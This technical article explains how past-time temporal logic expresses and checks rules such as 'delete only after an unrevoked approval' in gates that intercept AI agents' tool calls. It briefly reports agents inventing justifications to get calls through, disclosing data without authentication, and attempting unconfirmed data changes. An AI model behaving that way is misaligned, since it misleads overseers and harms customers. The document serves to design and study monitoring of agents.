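# Past-time temporal logic for rules that permit an agent's action only after an earlier event

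## Rules that depend on what an agent has already done

Past-time temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what has happened so far in a sequence of events. Its formulas express conditions such as "an approval came earlier" or "nobody has withdrawn the approval since". Engineers have used such formulas to monitor running software for about two decades, and developers of AI agents have recently begun to use them too. Many rules for agents permit an action only after an earlier event. For example, an agent may delete a customer's record only after somebody has approved the deletion.

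### Tool calls, traces and the gate

The agents here are language models connected to tools, which are functions in ordinary software that look up an order, send an email or move money. A tool call is the agent's structured request to run one of these functions, which other software then carries out. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model Claude emits a request with a tool's name and arguments, the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then requests another tool or stops.

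A developer can place a gate between a model's request for a tool call and the call's execution. The gate is a component outside the model that permits or refuses each call before it runs. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate in which the host program intercepts every call on its way to the tool and treats it as untrusted data, whatever the model has written in it. A gate covers only the calls that pass through it. When Anthropic's servers run a tool, such as web search, the developer's code normally sees the call only after it has finished, so a gate in that code is too late to stop it.

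An event is one recorded step of a run, such as a call request, a call completion or an approval. The trace is the finite sequence of events recorded so far, with the first event at position 0. Systems differ in what they record. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores each call's tool name, arguments, result and step number. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also stores information about the state of the tools, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) includes the messages between user and assistant. None of these systems needs access to the model's internal reasoning. The choice of what to record matters because a gate can't check a rule about approvals if the trace doesn't include them.

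Take a shop whose customer-service agent works on one customer record at a time. Seven kinds of event can occur:

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| search | the agent looks up the record |
| approve | a supervisor approves the deletion of the record |
| revoke | the supervisor withdraws the approval |
| delete | the agent requests the deletion of the record |
| pay | the agent requests a refund to the customer |
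| notify | the agent requests a message to the customer |
| finish | the agent ends the run |

The supervisor produces the approve and revoke events through a channel that the agent cannot write to, and the agent produces the other five events. When the agent proposes a call, the gate provisionally appends it to the trace and checks the result, as in Kamath et al. and in Elkoussy and Perez. If the gate refuses the call, it removes it from the trace.

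The example makes two simplifications. Unless a variant changes this, exactly one event occurs at each step, an assumption that *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) also makes for business processes. Every event also concerns the same record, so an approval can never belong to a different one. Real gates must check that an approval matches the record. In the travel-booking example in *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), the agent must check the distance of a route before booking it, and a check for Toronto–Chicago does not count towards a booking for Toronto–Montreal.

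### Why the current call is not enough

Suppose the shop's rule is "delete a record only after approval". Here are three traces that end in the same delete call, with identical arguments:

| Trace | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | search | approve | delete | |
| B | search | notify | delete | |
| C | search | approve | revoke | delete |

The deletion is right in trace A and wrong in trace B, but the pending call is the same in both. A check that reads only that call must therefore either refuse the legitimate deletion in A or allow the illegitimate one in B. A more sophisticated check of the same call doesn't help, because the difference between A and B lies outside the call.

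In trace C, an approval came earlier, so the rule as worded permits the deletion, though the shop almost certainly did not intend that. The stricter rule "delete only if there has been an approval and no revocation since" forbids it. To enforce the stricter rule, a gate must track the order of earlier events as well as whether they occurred.

The call could carry the evidence itself, but an "approved" argument that the agent sets to true would be unreliable, because the model writes the arguments and models sometimes write whatever gets the call through. Anand and colleagues saw agents invent an "urgent reason" in order to book business class. A signed approval token, which the agent could pass along but not forge, would be better because a check of the call alone could then establish that somebody approved the deletion at some time. That check would not show whether the supervisor has since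 revoked the approval, as in trace C, or whether the agent has already used the same token on an earlier call.

A more serious alternative is a flag. The shop's software sets a variable to true at approve and to false at revoke, and the gate reads the variable at each delete. This works, and most programmers would probably do it this way for a single rule. The flag summarizes the trace, though, so the gate's decision no longer depends on the current call alone. Kekatos and colleagues accept that hand-written rules with enough stored state can do the job, but they object that programmers write the bookkeeping afresh for each application, in code that is hard to audit or reuse. On this view, a temporal logic is useful because it gives such rules one notation with a fixed meaning, from which software can work out the necessary bookkeeping.

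A precondition rule permits an action only if the earlier trace meets a stated condition. Kekatos and colleagues write five such rules, each requiring a matching approval, consent or confirmation earlier in the trace before a risky action. The risky actions are destructive operations, disabling protections, making payments, sending data to outsiders and controlling devices. One of the recorded runs they replay consists of a database search, a read, a confirmation for deletion and a delete. Their rule raises no alarm because the confirmation precedes the deletion.

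Business policies in benchmarks contain many such rules. *τ²-Bench*, a test of customer-service agents by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), gives the agent a written policy for a fictional retailer. The agent must first establish who the customer is, by email address or by name and zip code, even if the customer volunteers a user ID. Before it cancels, modifies, returns or exchanges an order, it must list the details and obtain an explicit "yes". Both are precondition rules. The policy also allows the agent to cancel an order only while its status is "pending", but the gate can enforce this rule without any history by checking the current status in the database. The policy for the benchmark's airline domain includes a warning that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules, so compliance with them depends on the agent.

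That care sometimes fails. Kamath and colleagues describe a test on the earlier version of this benchmark in which a customer asks to return a digital camera. The agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without authenticating anybody. A guardrail that uses a second language model to judge the agent's output against the policy was running at the time, but it did not prevent the lookup. Such an agent routinely reads orders, and this lookup was wrong only because the agent had not authenticated the customer first.

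Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on *τ²-Bench* behind their gate, which stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 338 would have changed data without the customer's confirmation. The gate stopped 411 because a required earlier event was missing or out of order, mostly because the agent had not yet authenticated the customer or read the record it wanted to change. The 411 should be read with caution, because 164 of them broke no rules except two that the researchers had made stricter than the benchmark's own. The models are also small, so the counts are weak evidence of how often a frontier model would make these mistakes.

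### Looking forward and looking back

In a temporal logic, a statement can be true at one time and false at another, and operators let it refer to other times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Prior developed the modern form from the early 1950s, largely because he was interested in determinism and free will. Computer scientists adopted it to describe what programs do over time. The most widely used version is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 and which treats time as a single line of separate steps.

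The smallest statements in such a logic are atomic propositions, which contain no logical or temporal operators and are true or false at each position of the trace. The shop example has one for each kind of event, so "approve" is true at position 1 of trace A and false at positions 0 and 2. Atomic propositions can be more detailed. For example, Elkoussy and Perez have one that is true when the agent has called a given tool with given arguments. The ordinary connectives combine atomic propositions, with ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then".

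Temporal operators then move the point of evaluation. The future-time operators move it towards the end of the trace:

- X φ ("next"): there is a next position, and φ holds there.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later position.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every position from now until just before that.
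- φ W ψ ("weak until"): either φ U ψ holds, or φ holds from now to the end and ψ need never occur.

"Now" belongs to the future in this list, as is usual in computer science. Prior's own F and G leave the present moment out.

With these operators, the shop's rule becomes (¬delete) W approve, or "no deletion until an approval". Anand and colleagues write their distance rule in the same way. Weak until (W) is the right choice because a run with no approvals and no deletions is acceptable. With U instead, every run would have to include an approval.

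The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates LTL with G(¬auth → ¬access), which forbids access to data in any state where the agent is not authenticated. A formula of the same form for the shop, G(¬approve → ¬delete), would forbid every deletion, even the one in trace A, because the event at that position is delete and therefore not approve. The survey's formula works because "auth" stands for a lasting condition. Software outside the formula has to track the history, switching "auth" on at login and off at logout.

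Past-time operators move the point of evaluation back towards position 0. The four in common use are "previously", "once", "historically" and "since". With "once", the rule reads roughly as "if the present event is a deletion, then once, at an earlier position, there was an approval".

Under the usual convention for finite traces, set out in *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026), a future-time formula is true of a trace if it holds at the first position, and a formula with only past-time operators is true if it holds at the last. A future-time formula thus describes the whole run from its beginning, while a past-time formula describes the present moment in light of what led up to it. For a gate, the present moment is the call that the agent has just proposed.

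Some future-time formulas are hard for a gate to enforce. "Every refund must eventually be followed by a message to the customer" is G(pay → F notify). After search and pay, the formula is false on the trace so far, but the agent may still send the message, so the gate has no grounds yet to refuse anything. Elkoussy and Perez leave rules of this type out of their live checks and evaluate them when the run is over. In contrast, the first deletion without an earlier approval permanently violates the rule (¬delete) W approve, and the gate can detect this as soon as the agent proposes the call. A gate can therefore check precondition rules in time whether they are written with future-time or past-time operators, so the case for past-time operators has to rest on other grounds.

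The case for past-time operators could rest on whether they make rules like "delete only after approval" shorter or easier to write correctly, since they do not make new rules expressible. As *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) points out, the future-time and pure-past logics of finite traces can express the same properties, and neither is always more compact. For some properties, the shortest past-time formula is exponentially longer than the shortest future-time one, and for others the reverse is true. Those are worst cases, and the difference may be much smaller for a rule as simple as "delete only after approval".

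Another possible reason to use past-time rules is that they may be easier to evaluate call by call as the trace grows. *Recognizing LTLf/PLTLf Goals in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2021) uses pure-past formulas because they are expected to have a computational advantage when a goal is naturally a statement about the past. That paper is about inferring an agent's goal from its actions. A gate has a narrower job and less time to do it, since it must return a decision before each call runs.

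## What "previously", "once", "historically" and "since" mean

A past-time formula is true or false at a position of a trace, so an operator's definition must state which positions determine its value. The notation σ, i ⊨ φ means that formula φ holds at position i of trace σ. An implication φ → ψ is false only where φ holds and ψ does not, so a rule of the form "delete → …" can be false only at a deletion and can therefore stop only deletions.

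Two operators are enough to define the other two. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023), in *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL*, define "previously" (they call it "yesterday") and "since" like this:

- σ, i ⊨ Y φ if i > 0 and σ, i − 1 ⊨ φ.
- σ, i ⊨ φ S ψ if there is a position j ≤ i such that σ, j ⊨ ψ, and σ, k ⊨ φ for every k with j < k ≤ i.

Y φ holds if there is an event immediately before the present one and φ held there. φ S ψ holds if ψ was true at some position j, at or before the present, and φ has been true at every position after j, up to and including the present. Two details of this definition cause trouble later. If j is the present position, φ need not hold anywhere. If j is earlier, φ must hold at the present position too.

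"Once" and "historically" are abbreviations:

- O φ stands for true S φ. Since "true" holds everywhere, all that remains of the definition is that φ holds now or held at some earlier position.
- H φ stands for ¬O ¬φ. There is no position up to now at which φ fails.

Symbols and names vary between authors. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (Ulus, 2026) uses P for "once". Dogwood, the policy language in AWS's *Temporal policies*, uses "formerly within" for "once" with a time limit.

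The next table shows the operators' values at every step of a trace D, in which the supervisor approves a deletion, withdraws the approval and then approves again. Its last row shows a weaker version of "since", written WS.

| Formula | 0: search | 1: approve | 2: notify | 3: revoke | 4: approve | 5: delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y approve | false | false | true | false | false | true |
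| O approve | false | true | true | true | true | true |
| H ¬revoke | true | true | true | false | false | false |
| ¬revoke S approve | false | true | true | false | true | true |
| ¬revoke WS approve | true | true | true | false | true | true |

Y approve is true only at the step immediately after an approval. O approve becomes true at position 1, and no later event can make it false. H ¬revoke becomes false at the revocation at position 3 and stays false, even though the supervisor approves again at position 4. Only "since" reflects the supervisor's latest decision, becoming false at position 3 and true again at position 4.

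A combination of "once" and "historically" therefore can't replace "since" in the shop's stricter rule. The formula O approve ∧ H ¬revoke, one rendering of "approved and not revoked", is false at position 5 even though the approval is valid there. It would lock the record forever after a single revocation, because H ¬revoke could never become true again.

### Strong and weak "since"

The S defined above is strong "since", which requires that ψ occurred at some point. Weak "since" does not. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002), show that each version is definable from the other:

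- φ WS ψ is equivalent to (φ S ψ) ∨ H φ.
- φ S ψ is equivalent to (φ WS ψ) ∧ O ψ.

In trace D the two versions differ only at position 0, before the first approval, but that case matters most for a gate. The rule delete → (¬revoke WS approve) permits the trace "search, delete" even though nobody has approved anything, because nobody has revoked anything.

Weak "since" suits a permission that exists by default and that somebody can suspend and restore. Havelund and Roşu give a similar example, in which an operator has watched a web server for the past day. The strong form of their condition holds if the server restarted during that time and has not been down since. The weak form also holds if the server has not been down at all, which is presumably what the operator wants to know.

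Ulus recommends weak operators for finite behaviours, which may be too short for the strong ones to give a sensible answer. That advice is reasonable for judging whether a run has gone wrong so far, but it is bad for a precondition rule, because the gate should refuse the deletion when the trace is too short to contain an approval.

### Four kinds of precondition

Most "only after an earlier event" rules follow one of four patterns when written with these operators. The table shows each formula with one trace whose last call the gate permits and one whose last call it refuses. In the refund rule, "approve" stands for approving a refund.

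| Condition on the approval | Formula | Permitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happened at some time | delete → O approve | approve, notify, delete | search, notify, delete |
| It is still in force | delete → (¬revoke S approve) | approve, revoke, approve, delete | approve, revoke, delete |
| One action uses it up | pay → Y(¬pay S approve) | approve, pay, approve, pay | approve, pay, pay |
| It is recent | delete → O[0,60] approve | approve at minute 0, delete at minute 45 | approve at minute 0, delete at minute 90 |

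The rule with "once" is the simplest and the most permissive. "Once" never expires, so one approval permits every later deletion, even if the supervisor gave it long ago or later revoked it. This is harmless where the earlier event establishes something lasting, such as that the agent has looked up the record, but it is a poor fit for consent. The refund version, pay → O approve, permits the trace approve, pay, pay, pay, in which the shop refunds the customer three times on a single approval.

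In the rule for an approval still in force, the left side of "since" lists the events that would cancel the approval, and there can be more than one. For instance, the shop might also want the approval cancelled if a search showed that the record had changed. The rule would then be ¬(revoke ∨ changed) S approve, and the gate would have to record "changed" as a further proposition. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has a similar pattern for bank transfers, in which the agent may transfer money after a balance check unless another specified call has completed since the check. After a new balance check, the agent may transfer money again.

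The single-use rule puts the action on the left side of "since", so each payment cancels the approval that permitted it. Business process analysts have used the same formula for some time. In Declare, a language that describes a process by the rules its runs must obey, the template "Alternate Precedence" requires y before every x, with no other x in between. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* defines it as G(x → Y(¬x S y)). In one of the paper's examples, either a or w must precede every b in this way. The trace a, b, c, f, u, w, b satisfies this constraint because a precedes the first b and w occurs between the two b's.

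Approvals do not accumulate under this rule. In the trace approve, approve, pay, pay, the gate blocks the second payment because a payment has occurred since the most recent approval. A longer formula could let two approvals cover two refunds, but no formula could do this for unlimited numbers. Every pure-past formula is equivalent to a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and so can't keep an unlimited count of unused approvals.

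The rule about recent approvals needs a trace with clock times. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) uses past-time metric temporal logic for long-running systems. In this logic, each event i has a timestamp τᵢ and each operator may have an interval I. The formula φ S_I ψ now also requires that τᵢ − τⱼ lies in I, where j is the position at which ψ held. O_I φ again stands for true S_I φ. With times in minutes, O[0,60] approve holds if there was an approval at most 60 minutes ago.

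Agent developers use limits on this scale. *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical system in which an agent may send outreach messages only if a patient query occurred within the previous hour. Kekatos and colleagues consider consent that lapses after 24 hours.

These conditions can be combined. The formula delete → (¬revoke S[0,60] approve) requires an approval that is both recent and unrevoked. A stricter policy from Sankar and colleagues requires a confirmation before certain sensitive actions. The confirmation must be no more than ten minutes old, must not have been used by an earlier action, and must belong to the current state of the data.

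### Whether the present event counts

The Y in the single-use rule, "pay only if there has been no payment since the approval", is easy to leave out. Without it, the formula is pay → (¬pay S approve), which wrongly counts the current payment as one made since the approval. In the trace search, approve, pay, the payment is at position 2. If j is 1, where the approval is, ¬pay has to hold at position 2, but the event there is a payment. If j is 2, there has to be an approval at position 2, and there is none. The formula therefore refuses this payment, and it refuses every other payment for the same reason, unless the payment's own event also contains an approval, which can't happen while each step has exactly one event.

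Y moves the evaluation back to the event before the payment. At position 1 of the same trace, ¬pay S approve is true because the approval occurs at that position. The pending payment no longer makes the formula false, but any earlier payment after the approval still does.

The faulty formula is correct under the definition of "since" that readers from philosophy may know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the relation "earlier than" is usually strict, meaning that no moment is earlier than itself. Under a strict "since", j must come before i, and φ needs to hold only at the positions between them. With the inclusive "since" defined above, this is Y(φ S ψ). Similarly, a strict "once" is Y O φ.

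Whether "once" includes the present event makes no difference to delete → O approve, because a deletion can't also be the approval. It matters when a rule depends on earlier actions of the same kind. "Delete at most once" is written delete → ¬Y O delete. Without the Y, the rule would block even the first deletion, because O includes the present event.

Sometimes a rule needs the inclusive reading. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, by Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, describes a rule that limits a user's withdrawals over 30 days to less than 10,000. The rule attaches the interval [0,30) to "once". The interval contains zero, so the present moment counts. If the rule left out the pending withdrawal, the user could exceed the limit by one withdrawal of any size.

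The single-use rule cannot be written without Y if the trace records only one kind of payment event. In the trace approve, pay, pay, the rule has to be true at position 1 and false at position 2. The two payments are identical, so every atomic proposition has the same value at both positions, and so does anything built from atomic propositions with "not", "and" or "or". Now suppose that φ and ψ each have the same value at both positions. If ψ is true there, φ S ψ is true at both. If ψ is false there, φ S ψ is true only if ψ held at position 0 and φ has held since, and because φ has the same value at positions 1 and 2, so does φ S ψ. Since O and H are abbreviations for formulas with S, no formula built from these operators without Y can permit the first payment and refuse the second.

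AWS avoids the problem by recording a tool's request and its response as separate events in the trace. Its pattern for one-time approval requires that no transfer *response* has occurred since the approval. The request under consideration has no response yet, so it doesn't block itself and the pattern doesn't need Y. AWS warns that a rule against repeating a transfer within a minute would forbid transfers permanently if it matched requests, because each request would match itself.

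But the argument about identical events applies here too. If the agent sends two transfer requests before the gate has recorded the first response, the condition is true for both, and one approval permits two transfers. Sankar and colleagues prevent this by recording a reservation before the tool runs, which makes the approval unavailable from then on. The drawback is that the reservation stays in place when the outcome of a call is unknown, so the agent may need a new approval for a transfer that never went through.

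### Formulas that mean something else

Some mistakes, such as swapping the two sides of "since", produce a rule that never blocks an action. In delete → (approve S ¬revoke), the right side, ¬revoke, is true at every deletion because a deletion is not a revocation. The position j can therefore be the present one, which makes the whole condition true at every deletion, with or without an approval.

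The slip is understandable because the arguments don't follow the order of the events. "No revocation since the approval" puts the later condition first, in English and in the logic. Havelund and Roşu also offer an interval operator, [approve, revoke), which lists the events in order and which they say they often found more intuitive. It means there has been an approval and no revocation from then until now.

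The interval operator differs slightly from "since", even with the order corrected. It also rules out a revocation at the moment of the approval, whereas ¬revoke S approve only rules out later ones. This never matters in the shop, where each step has one event. But suppose a gate groups all events within a second into one step, and that step contains both an approval and a revocation. The approval then counts as valid under "since" but not under the interval operator. Refusing is safer, and an author who prefers "since" can get the same refusal by writing ¬revoke S (approve ∧ ¬revoke).

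A misplaced negation can also make a rule permit everything. "There has never been a revocation" is ¬O revoke, or equally H ¬revoke. The formula O ¬revoke means that at least one event so far was not a revocation. The deletion being checked always satisfies this formula, because it is not a revocation itself. Tests on legitimate runs will not reveal either mistake, since the faulty rule permits those runs too, so each rule also needs at least one test trace that it should refuse.

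Time windows interact with Y in a way that is harder to see. Suppose the shop wants each refund approval to work once and to last ten minutes, and somebody adds the window to the single-use rule:

pay → Y(¬pay S[0,10] approve)

Consider an approval at minute 0, a message to the customer at minute 5 and a payment at minute 180. Y moves the evaluation back to the message, and the ten minutes now count from there. At minute 5 the approval was five minutes old, so the rule permits a payment three hours after the approval. The window has to stay outside Y:

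pay → (Y(¬pay S approve) ∧ O[0,10] approve)

This version measures the approval's age at the time of payment. If one approval satisfies the first half and a different one satisfies the second, the latest approval satisfies both, because whenever any approval is unspent, the latest one is too, and the same is true of being less than ten minutes old.

Dropping Y and excluding the present by starting the window just after zero does not help either. That only prevents j from being the present position. The payment still violates ¬pay, so the rule still blocks every payment. Such a window can also exclude earlier events, because Basin, Krstić and colleagues' definition of traces in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective* allows two successive events to have the same timestamp.

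A window can have a lower limit instead of an upper one, which turns "since" into a check for overdue actions. Hublet and colleagues write the policy "whenever the system processes data, it must notify the user within 30 days" as

¬(¬notify S(30,∞) process)

where the interval means "more than 30 days ago". The formula is false if there was processing more than 30 days ago and there has been no notification since.

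However, a monitor evaluates this formula only when an event arrives, so it can miss a late notification. Suppose the system processes data on day 0 and notifies the user on day 40, ten days late, with no events in between. The formula is true on day 0 because nothing is overdue. It is also true on day 40, because the present event is a notification, which makes ¬notify false. With a clock event every day, the formula would be false on day 31. A gate that uses deadlines like this needs clock events in its trace.

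### The first event

Position 0 has no previous event, and in the usual semantics Y φ is false there, whatever φ is. Artale and colleagues, Hublet and colleagues, and Ulus all follow this convention. There is also a weak "previously", which is true at position 0 and agrees with Y everywhere else.

Havelund and Roşu instead give "previously φ" the same value as φ in the first state of a trace. They were building monitors for running programs at NASA, and a monitor may start long after the program does, so the first state in the trace need not be the first state of the program. Their best guess about the unseen past was that nothing had changed. They considered the usual convention, which makes "previously φ" false in the first state, but found it inconvenient when propositions are related. For example, if a railway gate is always either up or down, that convention makes both "previously up"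 and "previously down" false in the first state.

The two conventions disagree about this rule, which permits a deletion unless the event just before it was a revocation:

delete → Y ¬revoke

Suppose the rule is delete → Y ¬revoke and the first event of a run is a deletion. In the usual semantics, Y ¬revoke is false, so the gate refuses the call. Under Havelund and Roşu's convention, Y ¬revoke takes the value of ¬revoke at the deletion itself, which is true, so the gate permits the call. The rule delete → ¬Y revoke permits the call under both. The order of Y and the negation therefore matters at the first event in the usual semantics, but never under Havelund and Roşu's convention.

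The disagreement can also affect the single-use rule if a step may contain more than one event. Suppose the first step contains both an approval and a payment. In the usual semantics, the payment violates pay → Y(¬pay S approve) because no approval came before it. Under the other convention, Y has no effect at the first step, and ¬pay S approve is true there because of the approval. The rule therefore allows the payment based on an approval from the same step, which Y was supposed to prevent.

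Havelund and Roşu's convention also reduces expressive power. In the usual semantics, ¬Y true holds only at position 0, so it marks the first position, and (¬Y true) → search requires every run to begin with a search. Under their convention, Y true holds everywhere, so the same formula permits any first event. Artale and colleagues rely on such a marker in one of their proofs, in a formula that compares later events with the first one.

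The usual convention seems better for agents. A gate normally starts with the run, so position 0 is the run's beginning. Even when a gate joins a run late, Havelund and Roşu's guess suits lasting conditions, such as a railway gate being up, much better than momentary events. For example, an approval in the first recorded step is no reason to think another came before it.

### Tying an approval to its object

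All the formulas so far treat one approval as being as good as another. That works in the shop only because each trace concerns a single customer record. With several records in the trace, the propositions need arguments and the formulas need variables. Kekatos and colleagues write their rule for destructive operations as

∀a. (destructive(a) → O approved(a))

to which they add an operator for "always" at the front. For every value of a, a destructive operation on a requires an earlier approval for the same a. The shop's stricter rule becomes ∀r. (delete(r) → (¬revoke(r) S approve(r))). If the supervisor approves the deletion of record 17 and the agent then tries to delete record 42, the gate refuses, because the formula fails when r is 42. Revoking the approval for record 17 has no effect on record 42.

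The logic with variables and time windows is called metric first-order temporal logic. Basin, Krstić and colleagues define its semantics so that a formula is true or false at a position for a given assignment of values to its variables. The definitions of Y and S are otherwise unchanged.

A variable is useful only if its values identify the right thing. Kekatos and colleagues replay a recorded run that contains a confirmation and a deletion, which the monitor receives as the events approval(395) and destructive(395). The number 395 identifies the run, not the item to be deleted, because their general rules discard the arguments of the calls. Under these rules, a confirmation for one file would also cover the deletion of another file in the same run. Their more specific rules do read the arguments, for example to compare the recipient of a payment with values from earlier in the trace.

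Y needs care when a trace mixes several objects, because the event just before a call may concern a different one. A rule that an agent must read an order immediately before changing it would fail if the agent looked at a second order in between. To avoid this, Sankar and colleagues let a rule restrict the trace to events that share a resource, a conversation or a user, so that "previous" means the previous event for that order.

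## Stating the same rules with future-time operators

To compare a past-time rule with a future-time one, put G in front of the past-time rule, so that both describe a whole run. G(delete → O approve) is true at position 0 if delete → O approve is true at every position, which is what a gate enforces when it checks each event in turn. Three of the four kinds of precondition then have counterparts without past-time operators:

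| Condition on the approval | With past-time operators | With future-time operators only |
|---|---|---|
| It happened at some time | G(delete → O approve) | ¬delete W approve |
| It is still in force | G(delete → (¬revoke S approve)) | (¬delete W approve) ∧ G(revoke → (¬delete W approve)) |
| One action uses it up | G(pay → Y(¬pay S approve)) | (¬pay W approve) ∧ G(pay → WX(¬pay W approve)) |

WX φ ("weak next") is true if φ holds at the next position or if there is no next position. Plain LTL cannot express the fourth kind of precondition, a limit on the approval's age, because that limit needs time windows.

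### Proving the translations

All three proofs use the fact that the weak-until formula ¬delete W approve is false at position r exactly when there is a deletion at some position i ≥ r and no approval anywhere from r to i. An approval after such a deletion comes too late, because ¬delete has already failed. If there is no such deletion, then either no deletion occurs from r on or an approval comes no later than the first deletion, and weak until allows both cases.

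**An approval at some time.** Let r be 0. The formula ¬delete W approve is false exactly when a deletion occurs at some position i and no approval occurs from 0 to i. This is also exactly when O approve is false at some deletion, so G(delete → O approve) is false in the same traces.

**An approval still in force.** Strong "since" is equivalent to weak "since" together with "once", so the past-time rule splits into two rules:

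- G(delete → O approve)
- G(delete → (¬revoke WS approve))

The rule with "once" is equivalent to ¬delete W approve, as just shown. The rule with weak "since" fails at a deletion at i exactly when a revocation occurs at some r ≤ i and no approval occurs from r to i. ¬delete W approve is false at r exactly when there is such a deletion, so the rule is equivalent to G(revoke → (¬delete W approve)).

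If an author forgets the opening ¬delete W approve, the remaining formula is the weak "since" rule, which permits "search, delete".

**An approval that one action uses up.** Suppose the past-time rule fails at a payment at position i. If no approval occurs before i, then ¬pay W approve is false at position 0. Otherwise, a payment occurs at some position r between the latest approval before i and i itself. No approval occurs from r + 1 to i, so ¬pay W approve is false at r + 1, the position after a payment. The future-time rule therefore fails in both cases.

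For the other direction, suppose the future-time rule fails. Then some payment at i has either no approval before it, or no approval between it and an earlier payment at r. In the second case, every approval before i is also before r, so the payment at r comes between that approval and i. In either case, the past-time rule fails at i.

Only this last proof needs the assumption that each step has one event. If the first step contained both an approval and a payment, the past-time rule would reject the run and the future-time rule would accept it.

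The rule needs weak next because traces are finite. With the ordinary X, a payment at the end of the trace would violate the rule because no position follows it. A gate always checks a trace that ends in the pending call, so it would refuse every payment. The two versions of "next" agree on infinite traces, where every position has a successor, so a formula copied from a textbook on infinite traces can cause this error.

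### Why the until has to be weak

φ U ψ is equivalent to (φ W ψ) ∧ F ψ. If the shop's simplest rule used U instead of W, the run search, notify, finish would violate it because nobody approves anything, even though the run is harmless because nobody deletes anything.

*Finite-trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTLf)*, a documentation page for Shadow, a tool that evaluates AI agents, gives this reason for Shadow's choice. Shadow's must_call_before rule takes two tool names, and its compiler turns the rule into a weak until.

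A live gate that blocked a call whenever the formula was false on the trace so far would block the opening search and every other call until an approval arrived. In the single-use rule, strong until would require a fresh approval after every payment, even if the agent had no further payment to make, so the run "approve, pay, finish" would violate the rule.

### Why a translation always exists

The three translations are instances of the general result that past-time operators add no expressive power to LTL. Hans Kamp proved the main step in 1968, and Dov Gabbay, Amir Pnueli, Saharon Shelah and Jonathan Stavi completed the proof in 1980.

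The proof goes through first-order logic, in which formulas quantify over positions and compare them directly. The shop's simplest rule is then

∀x (delete(x) → ∃y (y ≤ x ∧ approve(y)))

In first-order logic, the past and the future differ only in the direction of an inequality. Hodkinson and Reynolds, in *Separation*, recount Kamp's theorem that "until" and "since" together can express every first-order property of a point in time, over flows of time such as the numbered positions of a trace. A 1980 result shows that the future-time operators alone suffice for statements about a whole run from its beginning. According to Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022), in *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages*, LTL and first-order logic are equally expressive over finite traces as well as infinite ones.

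Gabbay later found a method called separation, which makes it easier to see why the past can drop out. It rewrites a formula as a combination of parts, each of which depends only on the past, only on the present or only on the future. Hodkinson and Reynolds give an example that fits the shop if q stands for a deletion and r for the absence of an approval. The statement "at some later time there is a deletion with no approval before it" separates into three claims:

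- there was no approval before now;
- there is no approval now;
- there will be a deletion with no approval between now and then.

Nothing happens before position 0, so the claim about the past is true there. Deleting it leaves a statement about the present and the future. The same step works for any separated formula, because every purely past part has a fixed truth value at position 0. The resulting formula may be much longer than the original.

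The theorem therefore guarantees agreement only at the start of the trace. In *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past*, Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen call two formulas initially equivalent if they agree at position 0 of every trace, and globally equivalent if they agree at every position. The shop's two versions of "delete only after approval" are initially but not globally equivalent. In the trace approve, notify, delete, both are true at position 0. At position 2, G(delete → O approve) is still true because the approval came earlier, but ¬delete W approve is false because the trace from that position on contains a deletion and no approval.

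A gate that evaluated the future-time rule at the pending call would therefore refuse every deletion. The gate has to evaluate the rule from position 0, or keep enough information about the trace to get the same answer.

It is also unsafe to replace part of a rule with a formula that is only initially equivalent to it. For example, ¬revoke S approve has the same value as approve at position 0, because nothing has come earlier. But replacing it with approve inside G(delete → (¬revoke S approve)) gives G(delete → approve), which forbids every deletion in the shop. Developers can safely exchange whole rules that are initially equivalent, but exchanging parts requires global equivalence.

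### Precondition rules as safety properties

A property is a safety property if every violation shows up in some finite trace and later events cannot repair it. For infinite runs, Cimatti and colleagues require every violating run to have a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into an acceptable run. For finite traces, Roşu's *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* gives the simpler condition that every beginning of an acceptable trace is itself acceptable.

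Every rule of the form G α, where α is a pure-past formula, meets this condition. Whether α holds at a deletion depends only on the events up to that deletion, so if α is false there, later events can't change it. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, list precedence constraints, which require one event to come before another, among the usual examples. Roşu's examples could appear in an agent's policy. One requires authentication before the use of a resource. Another allows a system to take a user's command only if the user has logged in and has not logged out since. This rule has the same form as the shop's "still in force" rule.

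The converse also holds, so every safety property that LTL can express has the form G α for some pure-past α. A finite trace is "salvageable" if at least one continuation satisfies the property. If a run satisfies the property, every beginning of it is salvageable, because the run itself is a continuation. If a run violates a safety property, then by definition some beginning of it is not salvageable. The property is therefore equivalent to "always, the trace so far is salvageable". For ¬delete W approve, a trace is salvageable if each of its deletions had an approval before it, which gives G(delete → O approve) again.

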